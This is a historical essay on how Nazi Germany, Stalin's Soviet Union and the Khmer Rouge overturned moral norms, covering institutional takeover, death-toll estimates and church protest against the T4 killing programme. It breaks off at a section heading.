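# Rapid moral regression after totalitarian seizures of power

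## Moral regression and the three regimes

Moral regression is a society's loss of its earlier moral gains. Most often, people who had been regarded as neighbours and citizens lose that status and its protection, and treatment of them that most people would have condemned becomes permitted, then praised, and sometimes compulsory. Three twentieth-century governments caused such changes very quickly. Adolf Hitler's National Socialist (Nazi) party ruled Germany from 1933 to 1945. Joseph Stalin led the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until he died in 1953. The Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian communist movement under Pol Pot, held power from April 1975 to January 1979. Each regime caused a million or more deaths, and each needed large numbers of ordinary people to help, or at least to go along.

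This need for helpers makes the cases relevant to how durable ordinary morality is. Eight years after Hitler took office, Germans who had grown up under laws protecting Jewish citizens were shooting Jewish families into pits. Their convictions may have changed, or may never have been what they seemed. Or perhaps conduct can change enormously while convictions stay roughly the same. Deciding between these explanations requires defining the terms carefully.

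### Norms, attitudes and conduct

A moral norm is a shared rule about right conduct that people in a society expect one another to follow and penalise each other for breaking. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) point out that informal rules can govern behaviour without any formal code, and the penalty for breaking one may be as slight as a neighbour's coldness. A moral attitude is a person's private view of what is right or wrong, whether or not they express it or act on it.

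Social norms often differ from people's private attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The entry distinguishes a person's own view of what people ought to do from their belief about what others think they ought to do, and concludes that often only the latter affects behaviour. It cites Lyle Warner and Melvin DeFleur's 1969 study of discrimination, which found that the main influence on behaviour was what people believed society expected of them, rather than their own opinion.

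There are three things to track in a population under a new government: what people do, what they publicly approve and what they privately believe. Conduct can change in a day when police enforce a decree. Public approval usually takes longer, because newspapers, sermons and speeches have to change as well. Private belief is normally the slowest to change and the hardest to observe, since the people best placed to describe it have good reason to lie. For example, a German who stopped using a Jewish-owned shop in April 1933 may have feared the uniformed man at the door, wanted his neighbours to see him comply, or disliked Jews for years and welcomed the excuse, but the shopkeeper lost a customer in each case.

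People can also stop following a norm that is still in force. In 1972 the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik of Uganda went out alone so that nobody would expect a share of the kill. Later researchers disputed much of his portrait of the Ik. If he was right on this point, though, the rule requiring hunters to share was still in force even though sharing had largely stopped, because otherwise they would have had no reason to hide.

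In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) treat regression as a return to beliefs and attitudes that exclude outsiders from moral concern, and they think a sense of threat can trigger it. They concede that wider concern is not always better, but this matters little here, since no plausible morality counts it as a gain to strip a peaceful minority of its right to live. In a review of the book, Allan Gibbard argues that a world with less poverty and fewer killings is a better world, but that moral progress in the strict sense is improvement in the prevailing morality and in its hold on people. By the same reasoning, regression is a worsening of that morality and its hold, so a death toll in the millions is not enough to show how far a government's subjects came to approve of what it did.

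The last term, totalitarian regime, means a government that seeks control over all organised life, including education, information, work and family, and tolerates no independent power. *The Totalitarian Syndrome* reproduces Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski's list of six traits of such dictatorships: an all-embracing ideology, a single mass party, a system of terror, near-complete control of mass communication, near-complete control of weapons, and central direction of the economy. The philosopher Hannah Arendt put more weight on the ambition to transform human nature. As Brooker explains her view in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, an ideology with this aim gives its followers a reason to organise every part of life and a plan for doing so.

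*Is "totalitarianism" a thing?* (2020) objects that Arendt took her features of totalitarianism from the Nazi and Soviet cases and that they fall short of a definition. The objection is fair, and the three regimes also fit Friedrich and Brzezinski's list unevenly. Most German firms stayed in private hands. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had hardly any mass media to control, so its officials relied on village meetings. All three regimes aimed to leave no part of organised life outside the party's reach, though none fully succeeded, and "totalitarian" is best read as a word for that aim.

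### Germany, 1933–41

On paper, German norms before 1933 protected the people whom the Nazis later murdered. The German Empire gave Jews equal civil rights in 1871, and the republican constitution of 1919 promised equality before the law. Killing, assault and theft were crimes, and the Christian churches, to which more than nine in ten Germans belonged, considered them sins.

Even so, prejudice against Jews was old and respectable. Adolf Stoecker, a Protestant court chaplain, founded the Christian Social Party in 1878 and soon turned it against Jews. The German Social Party followed in 1889 and Otto Böckel's Antisemitic People's Party in 1890. At their peak, in the 1893 election, the anti-Semitic parties won 16 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag, the national parliament. They quarrelled, merged and split, and had little influence by 1914. But the much larger German Conservative Party had long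 since written hostility to Jewish influence into its programme. Few voters made hatred of Jews their main cause, but many tolerated it in a party they supported for other reasons.

Disabled people were also in a weak position. Buchanan and Powell describe how the eugenics movement, which had followers in many countries from the late nineteenth century, presented people with supposedly bad heredity as a burden and a danger to civilisation.

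Germany then suffered two decades of damage. About two million German soldiers died in the First World War, inflation wiped out savings in 1923, and some six million people were out of work by early 1932. Party militias fought in the streets. In July 1932 the Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote, their best result in a free election.

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, the day after a fire gutted the Reichstag building, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and on 23 March the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The Nazi Party organised a boycott of Jewish shops on 1 April. A law of 7 April removed most Jews, and many political opponents, from the civil service. In July the government outlawed all other parties and authorised compulsory sterilisation of people with conditions it considered hereditary.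 The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 stripped Jews of full citizenship and forbade marriage between them and other Germans. On 9–10 November 1938, in the Kristallnacht pogrom, Nazi squads and their helpers burned synagogues, wrecked shops and killed Jews across the country.

Systematic killing began with disabled people, after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the case of Helene Lebel, who had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. In August 1940 her parents in Vienna received notice of her transfer to an institution in Germany. Staff at Brandenburg murdered her with poison gas, and the official record gave a false cause of death. This falsification suggests that officials did not expect families to approve. After the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, German units and local helpers shot Jewish men and soon whole communities. In December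 1941 the first killing centre, at Chełmno in occupied Poland, began gassing its victims.

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* puts the number of Jews murdered over the whole period to 1945 at six million, nearly two in three of Europe's Jews. About 2.7 million died at killing centres and about two million in mass shootings and related massacres in more than 1,500 places; between 800,000 and a million died in ghettos and camps, and at least 250,000 in other acts of violence. The museum's figures for other victims include around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles, 250,000 to 500,000 Roma, and 250,000 to 300,000 disabled people. No single German document counts all the dead, so historians combine surviving transport and killing records with population data from before and after the war. Most of the killing happened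 after this chronology ends, and most of it happened outside Germany, out of sight of the German public, whereas the preceding eight years of exclusion took place in plain view.

### The Soviet Union, 1917–38

The Soviet case has no single takeover from which to date the moral regression. The Bolsheviks, the revolutionary party led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power in November 1917, and Stalin gained control of the party only about a decade later. By then, much of the older moral order was badly damaged.

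Before the First World War, the Russian Empire was a mostly peasant society. Its churches, mosques and synagogues taught that murder and theft were wrong, and villagers expected help from one another at harvest or after a fire. But the empire had never given its subjects equal rights. The tsars' governments discriminated openly by nationality and religion, and mobs had attacked Jewish districts in several waves of pogroms.

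In the 1917 election the Bolsheviks won 23.8 per cent of the vote, against 39.2 per cent for the Socialist Revolutionaries (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024, *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*). They dispersed the elected assembly in January 1918. During the civil war of 1918–22 the Bolsheviks and their opponents both shot prisoners and hostages, and armed bands murdered tens of thousands of Jews in Ukraine. Bolshevik detachments took grain from the villages by force. Peasants responded by planting less, and by 1921 the sown area was about 35 per cent smaller than in 1916. Around five million people died in the famine that followed. Lenin then allowed a market in food again, which gave the countryside some years of relative peace. Still, a young man whom the party sent to collect grain in 1930 had grown up amid executions and requisitioning. An account that begins in 1928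 therefore begins with norms already weaker than they had been in 1914.

Stalin was in control by 1928. In late 1929 the state began forced collectivisation, replacing family farms with large collective ones. The police deported peasants whom officials labelled "kulaks", supposedly rich exploiters. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households lived on collective farms. The harvest was poor that year, but the state kept taking grain. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop starving peasants from leaving, and deaths peaked in the following months.

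Markevich and colleagues used grain figures to help assess how far the state caused those deaths. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukraine kept about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, against an estimated need of 0.778. Had the state taken nothing from the villages, they would have had 1.01. The researchers also found that, among provinces with similar harvests, the state took more grain from those with more ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. Historians such as Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft had seen no specifically anti-Ukrainian policy and put more weight on bad weather. Nobody has found a document in which Stalin orders a famine in Ukraine, but the provincial figures make it hard to attribute the pattern of deaths to the weather.

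Estimates of the famine's death toll across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million. The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Demographic Research* gives 8.7 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) for 1932–34. Of these, 3.9 million were in Ukraine and 3.3 million in Russia, which had more than three times Ukraine's population. Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its people.

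The terror of 1937–38 instead worked by list and quota. According to the Hoover Institution, an order of 30 July 1937 from the NKVD, the secret police, allotted 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison or camp sentences among the regions, and panels that bypassed the courts approved the death sentences. Regional officials asked for higher quotas. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, which follows the historian Nicolas Werth, reports that this operation alone had led to 767,000 sentences and 387,000 shootings by November 1938. Parallel campaigns targeted Poles, Germans, Latvians and the wives of "traitors".

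In *Soviet Repression Statistics*, Ellman (2002) estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in 1937–38. NKVD records list 682,000 people shot, and registered deaths in detention and a small allowance for other shootings bring the count to 834,000. Ellman raised the minimum to 950,000 because the records omit some killings and because camp commanders released prisoners who were about to die, which kept those deaths out of the camp statistics. For the maximum, he used higher figures throughout and assumed that a quarter of the 644,000 people recorded as released had died by the end of 1938. Robert Conquest, working largely from memoirs and witnesses, had suggested two to three million. For all causes together, Ellman accepts about ten million excess deaths between 1926 and 1939, while Conquest's total of 16 to 18 million requires changing the census figures in ways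 most specialists find implausible.

### Cambodia, 1975–79

Most Cambodians were Theravada Buddhists, whose first precept forbids killing, and many young men spent a season or more as monks. Village life centred on respect for parents and elders, and families worked their own plots and ate together. Hostility towards the ethnic Vietnamese minority was also long-standing, and in 1970 government soldiers massacred large numbers of Vietnamese civilians.

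That was the first year of the Cambodian civil war. General Lon Nol had deposed the country's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, in March 1970. His army fought the Khmer Rouge for five years, and American aircraft bombed the countryside until August 1973. The National Research Council's *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* (2001) reports estimates of 300,000 deaths or fewer for the war years, with at most 150,000 due to the bombing. Refugees crowded into the capital, Phnom Penh. Before their victory, the Khmer Rouge had already begun to collectivise farming and punish dissent in the areas they held, so the change of regime reached many villages at least two years before the official date.

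Khmer Rouge troops took Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and within days emptied it of perhaps two million people, including hospital patients. The new government abolished money and markets, closed most schools and forced monks to disrobe. It sent city people to rural cooperatives as "new people", with fewer rights and often less food than the "base people" who had lived under Khmer Rouge control during the war. Communal kitchens replaced family meals. From 1976 the leadership purged growing numbers of its own party members, and it singled out the Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority, for killing. Vietnam invaded in late December 1978 and captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979.

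Nobody registered deaths under the Khmer Rouge, so demographers work backwards from populations counted before and after. The calculation is simple in principle:

excess deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births − deaths expected in normal conditions + arrivals − departures

Every term on the right of the population equation is an estimate. Some researchers worked instead from survivors' testimony about dead relatives. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, reviewed nine earlier estimates made by these methods, which ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million deaths. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge produced the highest by adding up reported deaths without checking for duplicates. Without the highest and the lowest, the range was 1.0 to 2.1 million. Heuveline then made a new estimate by varying the equation's inputs across their plausible ranges. The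 median is 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the population at risk, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 2.8 million. Experts for the tribunal that tried surviving Khmer Rouge leaders estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, of which 800,000 to 1.3 million were violent (Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results*, 2010). Hunger, exhaustion and untreated disease caused most of the others.

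### What each regime overturned and what it kept

Each of the three governments kept much of the morality people had learned as children and demanded some of it more strictly than before.

| Regime | Norms it overturned | Norms it kept or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Equal standing of citizens before the law; respect for the safety and property of Jewish neighbours; a doctor's duty to disabled patients; protection of civilians and prisoners in war | Honesty, hard work and comradeship among "racial comrades"; charity towards needy Germans |
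| Stalin's Soviet Union | A peasant's claim to land and harvest; religious duties; fair trial; the rule that relatives do not answer for each other's offences | Honest labour; respect for public property; loyalty to comrades; from the mid-1930s, stable marriage |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | Buddhist observance; parents' authority; private property; care for the sick and weak | Frugality; hard work; sexual restraint; truthfulness towards the party |

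In Germany, moral rules often kept their wording but applied to fewer people. Buchanan and Powell cite a Nazi teachers' manual that instructed schools to teach the Golden Rule, treating others as one would wish to be treated, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, drew the same distinction when he addressed his officers in October 1943. He praised them for having stayed "decent" through the murder of the Jews, and said that any SS man who kept even one mark of the victims' property for himself would die for it.

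Soviet officials used the existing norm against theft to punish people it might have protected. A decree of August 1932 made theft of collective-farm property punishable by death, or by ten years in a camp if there were mitigating circumstances, and courts used it against hungry peasants who picked up leftover ears of grain. The state could also publicly endorse a principle and violate it. Bolshevik doctrine held all nationalities equal while the state took extra grain from Ukrainian districts, and the constitution of December 1936 guaranteed citizens against arbitrary arrest less than eight months before the NKVD sent out its arrest quotas.

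Loyal members of the favoured group were less safe in the two communist states than in Germany, where a conforming "racial comrade" in good health had fairly little to fear from the police. Stalin had much of his party's Central Committee shot. In Phnom Penh the Khmer Rouge ran a prison code-named S-21, and many of the more than 12,000 people its staff sent to their deaths had been Khmer Rouge soldiers or officials.

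## Taking over the institutions that upheld the old norms

The rules that these regimes overturned had always depended on outside enforcement as well as private conviction. A German employer who cheated his workers might face a labour court, a doctor who harmed a patient could lose his licence, and a Russian peasant who stayed at home when a neighbour's barn burned could expect no help at his own fire. Courts, employers, professional associations, churches, village assemblies and sports clubs all helped enforce the rules, though the people in them usually did not think of this as enforcing morality.

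Whoever controls the institutions that upheld the old norms can reverse the rewards and penalties without first persuading anyone. The new rulers begin by replacing the people at the top. The replacements expel members who belong to a targeted group or seem likely to object, and then change the grounds for appointment, promotion and dismissal. Much of the remaining change comes from ordinary members, who see colleagues complying, assume that they approve or at least would not back an objector, and comply too. Private attitudes need not change. A hospital director who believed in 1932 that ancestry was irrelevant to medicine could still believe it in 1934, after dismissing his Jewish assistants.

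### Germany in 1933, month by month

The Nazis brought state governments, professions and private associations under party control in a process they called *Gleichschaltung*, or "coordination". Most of it took about six months.

According to a timeline by the history association Weimarer Republik e.V., an auxiliary police made up of men from the SA, the Nazi Party's militia, was created in February 1933. A Berliner beaten up by SA men now had to complain to a force that included SA men. The Reichstag Fire Decree of 28 February suspended civil liberties and allowed the national government to take over the powers of the German states, which ran most of the police, courts and schools. According to *1933 key dates*, a chronology by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), the government used the decree on 9–11 March to overthrow the state governments and install commissars who answered directly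 to Berlin.

The Nazis did not win an absolute majority in the election of 5 March, so they needed other parties' votes to pass the Enabling Act of 23 March, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. The Conservatives and the Catholic Centre Party voted for it. The police had already arrested Communist and many Socialist opponents, and as USHMM notes, only the remaining Socialists voted against. Because the act gave every later measure a legal form, judges and civil servants trained to ask whether an order was lawful lost their most natural ground for refusing.

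The civil service law of 7 April changed the institutions' staff more than any other measure. German judges and professors were state employees, as were many teachers and doctors, so it covered a large share of the people who applied rules to others. It also applied to humbler jobs. USHMM reproduces a letter in which Berlin's transit authority dismissed an employee named Viktor Stern under the law, effective 20 September. A companion law put Reich governors in charge of the states, which, according to Weimarer Republik e.V., completed the dissolution of Germany's federal structure.

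The Nazis took over the trade unions in May. The government made 1 May a paid national holiday, as the labour movement had long demanded, and union leaders encouraged their members to join the celebrations, hoping that cooperation would save their organisations. The next day the SA occupied the union offices and arrested many of those leaders. The German Labour Front, a party organisation, took over the unions' members and money. The government banned the Social Democratic Party in June. The Centre Party, whose votes had helped pass the Enabling Act, dissolved itself in early July.

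Many smaller organizations brought themselves into line with the party before anyone ordered them to. A choir or gymnastics club would typically replace its elected committee with a single leader acceptable to the party and expel its Jewish members. The German boxing association expelled the champion Erich Seelig in April 1933 because he was Jewish. Doctors also acted early. In late March 1933, about two weeks before the civil service law, the chairman of the two largest medical associations accepted Gerhard Wagner, head of the National Socialist Physicians' League, as their new leader. The party had founded the League in 1929 as part of what Weindling describes as a strategy to win over the middle-class professions.

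Self-interest helped, because every Jewish doctor who lost a post left a vacancy for somebody else. *The Medical Professional Elimination Program* also explains that the exclusion came in stages because removing all Jewish doctors at once would have devastated German medical care. Jewish doctors lost public posts and health-insurance work from 1933 but kept their licences until 1938. Each step was small enough that non-Jewish colleagues could tell themselves it would be the last.

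The Nazis never brought the churches fully under their control. In July 1933 the Vatican signed a treaty, the Concordat, under which the Catholic Church kept control of its own affairs while its clergy stayed out of party politics. Among Protestants, the regime backed the "German Christians", who wanted a Nazified national church, but their opponents organised the Confessing Church, and neither side won outright.

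### How far one profession complied

Compliance is easiest to measure where researchers have traced every holder of a particular post. In *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany*, Schneider, Wolters and Seifert (2025) traced the heads of pharmacology institutes in Germany and Austria through party card files, ministry personnel records and post-war denazification papers. Forty-eight directors worked under the Nazis. The files prove that 30 of them, or 63 per cent, were party members. Another 13 belonged to other Nazi organisations but, as far as the records show, not to the party. The remaining five have no recorded Nazi affiliation. The study cites the historian Michael Kater's estimate that about 49 per cent of all German doctors were party members. Actual membership may have been higher, because many party files disappeared at the end of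 the war.

Only two of the 30 had joined the party before 1933, when membership brought no career advantage. Eleven joined in 1933 and the other 17 between 1937 and 1941. In between, the party closed its rolls to keep out opportunists. This pattern looks much more like career calculation than sudden conversion, though Schneider and colleagues rightly add that people who joined for their careers still knew what they were joining.

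The regime also created a Nazi profession by expelling some directors and choosing new ones. Between 1933 and 1938 the authorities expelled nine directors they classed as "non-Aryan". One of them, Otto Loewi of Graz, had to hand over his Nobel Prize money to get out of prison. Of the 27 directors who took office from 1933 onwards, 22 were party members. This implies that only eight of the 21 already in post were members.

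An academic could refuse a post vacated by the purge, but one refusal could not stop the takeover while someone else wanted the job. Otto Krayer turned down the chair at Düsseldorf because its Jewish holder, Philipp Ellinger, had lost it in the purge. Krayer emigrated, and in 1934 the post went to Otto Girndt, a party member and stormtrooper, against the wishes of the local faculty.

Membership of Nazi organisations is only a rough guide to what people believed. Walther Straub of Munich never joined one, yet in 1936 he celebrated rearmament in a speech to his fellow pharmacologists and offered their services for research on poison gas. Wolfgang Heubner in Berlin repeatedly criticised the regime and tried to protect his staff from it, but he still served it by doing research for the armed forces, including work on combat gases.

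### Destroying institutions in the Soviet Union and Cambodia

The Bolsheviks began by destroying the institutions that had upheld the old norms. Within weeks of taking power they abolished the existing courts and the organised bar, and early in 1918 they stripped religious bodies of their property and legal standing. Parishes had fed widows and shamed drunkards, but a law of April 1929 confined congregations to worship and forbade them to run charities, mutual-aid funds or classes for children. Officials then closed most of the churches. Of some 50,000 Orthodox churches before the revolution, a few hundred were still open by 1939, and mosques and synagogues fared little better.

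In the villages this coincided with forced collectivisation. Activists often shut the church and took down its bells in the same weeks that they set up the collective farm. In July 1930 the Russian government abolished the village commune wherever collectivisation was largely complete. The commune was the assembly of households that divided up the land and settled quarrels. A farm chairman acceptable to the party now decided who got work, horses and grain, and villagers had to rely on him for the help in bad years that they used to get from their neighbours.

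Peasants resisted collectivization, and for a time they succeeded. The police counted more than 13,000 disturbances in 1930, many led by women defending churches or cows. In March Stalin blamed local officials for excesses and allowed people to leave the collective farms. The share of households on them fell from over half to under a quarter by the summer. The state then drove it up again with taxes, deportations and grain seizures.

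The Bolsheviks treated the skilled professions differently, with methods closer to the German ones, because they could not run mines or hospitals without them. In 1928 prosecutors put 53 engineers and technicians from the Shakhty coalfield on trial for sabotage, a warning to every specialist trained under the tsar. In 1932 the party replaced the existing writers' groups with a single union, which came to control access to flats and holidays as well as publication.

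The Khmer Rouge destroyed more than either of the other regimes, and much faster. Emptying the towns broke up workplaces, neighbourhoods and professional bodies within days. After the regime abolished money and markets, a family could no longer buy food for itself or for a hungry stranger, and once communal kitchens replaced family meals, a cooperative's chief could cut off a disobedient person's rations. Cambodia had roughly 3,000 Buddhist monasteries and some 60,000 monks before the war. Cadres forced the monks into farm work and turned many monasteries into storehouses or prisons. The 1976 constitution promised freedom of belief but forbade "reactionary" religion, and it provided for courts that never functioned. The party, which called itself Angkar ("the Organisation"), took over roles that had belonged to parents, monks and employers, including arranging marriages.

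Capturing an institution seems to work differently from destroying it. A captured medical association still has its membership lists, its skills and its patients' trust, and new leaders can turn these to new purposes within a month. Many members will volunteer to help. A regime that destroys an institution gives up those advantages and has to build a substitute, usually with untrained people and much force. In return, it removes a place where opponents could meet and where people could keep following a shared rule.

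Destroying an institution does not reliably remove the beliefs it upheld. The Soviet census of January 1937 asked about religion two decades after the revolution, when most churches had been shut. Some 55 million people, more than half of those aged 16 and over, told an official that they were believers. Stalin's government suppressed the census. In 1943, needing patriotic support in the war, Stalin let the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch again, supervised by a state council. He had evidently concluded that a church under state control was more useful than a destroyed one. Still, three countries are too few for a firm conclusion. Cambodia had just come through a civil war and had far fewer trained officials than Germany, and either fact might explain as much about the Khmer Rouge's methods as a preference for destruction does.

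### How the T4 programme enlisted doctors and officials

The murder of disabled patients in Germany is the best test of how a society behaves when a regime has taken over only some of its institutions. Members of the medical profession, which the regime had taken over, carried out the killings. The strongest public opposition came from the Catholic Church, which it had not taken over.

USHMM's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* describes how the Nazi euthanasia programme worked. Philipp Bouhler, the head of Hitler's private chancellery, and Karl Brandt, Hitler's doctor, led it, starting with children. In August 1939 the interior ministry ordered doctors, nurses and midwives to report infants and children under three who showed signs of severe disability. Health officials then encouraged parents to send these children to special clinics, where staff killed them with overdoses or by starvation.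 At least 10,000 children died this way during the war, some as old as 17.

The programme for adults began in the autumn of 1939, when the organisers sent hospitals and nursing homes questionnaires worded like a statistical survey. The forms covered diagnosis, length of stay and, above all, capacity for work. Teams of three doctors, some of them eminent, decided from the forms who should die. Buses or trains took the patients to one of six killing centres, where staff murdered them with carbon monoxide in gas chambers disguised as showers. Families received a death certificate with an invented cause and an urn of ashes taken from a common pile. The operation was code-named T4 after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Its own statisticians counted 70,273 dead at the six centres between January 1940 and August 1941.

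Most of the people involved did work that resembled their ordinary jobs. A hospital director filled in a form, a clerk booked a bus, a consultant gave an opinion on a case. The organisers also took care to treat the killing as a medical procedure. *Six Values Never to Silence* describes how they spoke of "special treatment" and "putting to sleep", and how Brandt insisted that only doctors should operate the gas. The public trusted doctors to judge what was good for the sick, and the profession kept that trust under its new leadership.

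The law on murder changed less than the legal profession's willingness to enforce it. Hitler signed a secret authorisation, backdated to 1 September 1939, to protect the staff who killed patients from prosecution, but he never issued a statute, so the killings were still murder under article 211 of the penal code. Lothar Kreyssig, a Brandenburg judge responsible for the guardianship of many patients, complained to the justice minister, forbade hospitals to move his wards without his consent and refused to treat the authorisation as law. The ministry pushed him into retirement. In April 1941 it called the country's senior judges and prosecutors to Berlin, told them about the killing programme and instructed them to pass complaints upwards, and none of them objected.

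### From private letters to a public sermon

The killings at Hadamar did not stay secret. Bishop Antonius Hilfrich told the justice minister that local schoolchildren recognised the buses and called them the "murder-box" (*Letter from Bishop of Limburg to the Reich Minister of Justice*, 1941, German History in Documents and Images). He wrote that children taunted each other with the oven, and that old people begged not to go to a state hospital because they thought they would be next. He warned that false death notices were destroying people's respect for authority.

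Protestant churchmen had objected a year earlier. Boris Böhm describes their protests in a chapter of *NS-Euthanasie*, a volume of essays on the churches' reactions edited by Lorber, Schmoller and Schwanninger. Theophil Wurm, the bishop of Württemberg, wrote to two ministers in July and September 1940, asking whether Hitler knew and approved. Pastor Paul Gerhard Braune, who ran homes for disabled people near Berlin, investigated the transports and sent Hitler a memorandum. He then spent three months in custody, according to *Church representatives*, an account by the T4-Denkmal, the memorial to the victims. Friedrich von Bodelschwingh, the best-known head of a Protestant institution, condemned the killing and tried to stop it, but Böhm writes that in the autumn of 1940 he showed he was willing to compromise over patients with certain diagnoses. All three men worked through official channels,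 and the victims' families heard no clear public protest from the Protestant churches.

Cardinal Adolf Bertram, the chairman of the Catholic bishops, also preferred careful petitions. Clemens August von Galen, the bishop of Münster, finally spoke in public. In sermons on 13 and 20 July 1941, he attacked the Gestapo, the secret state police, for seizing monasteries in his diocese. On 3 August he spoke about the killing of patients. Galen (1941), *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, records that he read article 211 to the congregation. He said that article 139 obliged anyone who knew of a planned murder to report it, and that he had done so on 28 July, naming the hospital and the expected date of the transport. Neither the prosecutor nor the police had told him of any action. He also warned that a state which killed the "unproductive" would eventually kill old people and wounded soldiers.

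Officials' correspondence after the sermon shows that they were unsure what to do. Walter Tiessler, a party propaganda official, proposed hanging the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would then lose the support of the people of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war. He preferred to retaliate against the Church after victory. Galen went unpunished, but the regime punished people with less protection. USHMM's *German bishop condemns the killing of people with disabilities* reports that it persecuted lower clergy who read the sermon aloud, and Spartacus Educational's *August von Galen* reports that it executed three priests from Lübeck who had passed copies to soldiers.

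### Why Hitler halted the gassing

Hitler gave Brandt a verbal order to stop T4 on or about 24 August 1941, three weeks after the sermon. Historians disagree about why he gave it, and almost no reliable documents survive from the people around the decision. Winfried Süß weighs the rival explanations in *Gesundheitspolitische Entscheidungsprozesse*.

Götz Aly has argued that T4 stopped partly because it had reached its target of about 70,000 deaths. Süß doubts this, because the killing had gone much further in some regions than in others, which does not suggest a completed plan. After a talk with Bouhler in January 1941, Goebbels noted in his diary that 40,000 patients were gone and 60,000 still had to go, which suggests a target of 100,000. The order to stop also surprised T4's own managers. Another explanation is that the regime needed the staff and equipment to murder the Jews, but the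 earliest evidence of such a transfer dates from October, too late to explain a decision in August. Bouhler also had powerful rivals, above all Martin Bormann, the head of the party chancellery. Their hostility may have made the halt easier, though no document shows that it caused the halt.

Several Nazi doctors testified after the war that church protest, and Galen's sermon in particular, had ended the programme. None of them had taken part in the decision, so they may only have been guessing from the dates. Süß considers the sermon alongside the public mood that summer. The invasion of the Soviet Union was clearly going to last more than a few weeks, British bombers were hitting residential districts in the largely Catholic west, and the seizure of monasteries had already angered churchgoers, so a protest that the government might have ignored in 1940 had become dangerous. Lorber and colleagues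 also list several causes, including BBC broadcasts, Allied leaflets and a rumour that doctors were killing badly wounded soldiers.

The best evidence comes from the months that followed. In *Regionalisierter Patientenmord und Vernichtung im Osten* Süß cites testimony that Brandt asked Hitler several times to let the programme continue. Hitler refused each time, apparently because he wanted no further unrest while the war was going badly. He would have had no need to keep refusing if T4 had already finished its work. Public unease was therefore very probably the main reason for the halt, and the sermon expressed that unease openly in a way the regime found hard to suppress. It is impossible to say how much of the effect was due to Galen and how much to grieving families, rumours and bombing.

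### The killing after August 1941

The order covered only the organised gassing of adult patients. The murder of children continued, as did the killing of sick concentration-camp prisoners at three of the T4 centres. In August 1942 staff at Hadamar began killing patients again, this time with drugs and starvation, and other hospitals did the same. Historians compared asylum deaths with the number expected from pre-war rates and estimate that between 72,000 and 117,000 psychiatric patients died in this later phase, with even the lower figure slightly above T4's total.

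Süß's *Regionalisierter Patientenmord* makes a better case for a real break than Aly does for a planned continuation under central control. T4's employees expected the halt to be brief and went on sorting questionnaires, then spent months looking for other tasks that would keep their office open. When the killing resumed, regional officials had a large say in it. Saxony's party chief and health authorities promoted it eagerly, while the official in charge of asylums in the Rhineland was critical. Scattered killings by injection were also harder to protest against than the earlier transports, in buses that village children recognised.

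The halt also left T4 staff idle. Viktor Brack, one of T4's organisers, testified that Bouhler had him send them to Lublin in occupied Poland because Bouhler wanted to keep them together for a new programme after the war. Many of them later helped run the killing centres at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the Germans murdered Jews.

The protest halted the killing of most adult patients for about a year and ended the gassing of asylum patients on that scale, but it did not save the group as a whole.

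### What partial independence made possible

Doctors knew more about the killing than bishops did but protested less. Lifton writes in *The Nazi Doctors* that the psychiatrist Gottfried Ewald came closest of any physician to a clear protest. He attributes the general silence to doctors' Nazi affiliations, their habit of deferring to the state and gaps in medical ethics. He adds that most church leaders also went along with the regime or did nothing. But the government had no power to dismiss a bishop, whereas an ambitious doctor in 1941 depended on party-controlled bodies for his career.

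The churches could also gather information. Süß points out that they were the only large organisations left with channels of communication outside the regime's control. Nuns nursed in the asylums, priests buried the urns and parents confided in their pastors. A diocese that heard from fifty families with suspicious death certificates could work out what was happening, while a single family knew very little. A preacher could then tell hundreds of people at once, so that each of them knew that the others had heard it too. Total coordination would have removed these ways of gathering and spreading information, and the Khmer Rouge left no comparable organisation in place.

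Churchmen were independent enough to object, but they chose which victims to defend. The patients Galen defended were relatives of churchgoers. He did not extend his protest to the victims of the racial war in the east. On 14 September 1941, six weeks after his sermon, he wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". The mass deportation of Jews from Germany began the following month, and no German bishop preached a comparable sermon about it.

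## Redefining who deserves moral concern

Bishop Galen could defend disabled patients and endorse the war in the east without giving up the commandment against killing, because he applied it to the patients but not to the enemy.

All three regimes exploited this gap between a moral rule and its scope. Their leaders talked constantly about duty, honour, loyalty and sacrifice, and seldom called cruelty good. They told their followers that certain people had no claim to the protection of ordinary rules, or were the real aggressors. Someone who believed this could take part in persecution and still think himself decent.

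### Koonz on the "Nazi conscience"

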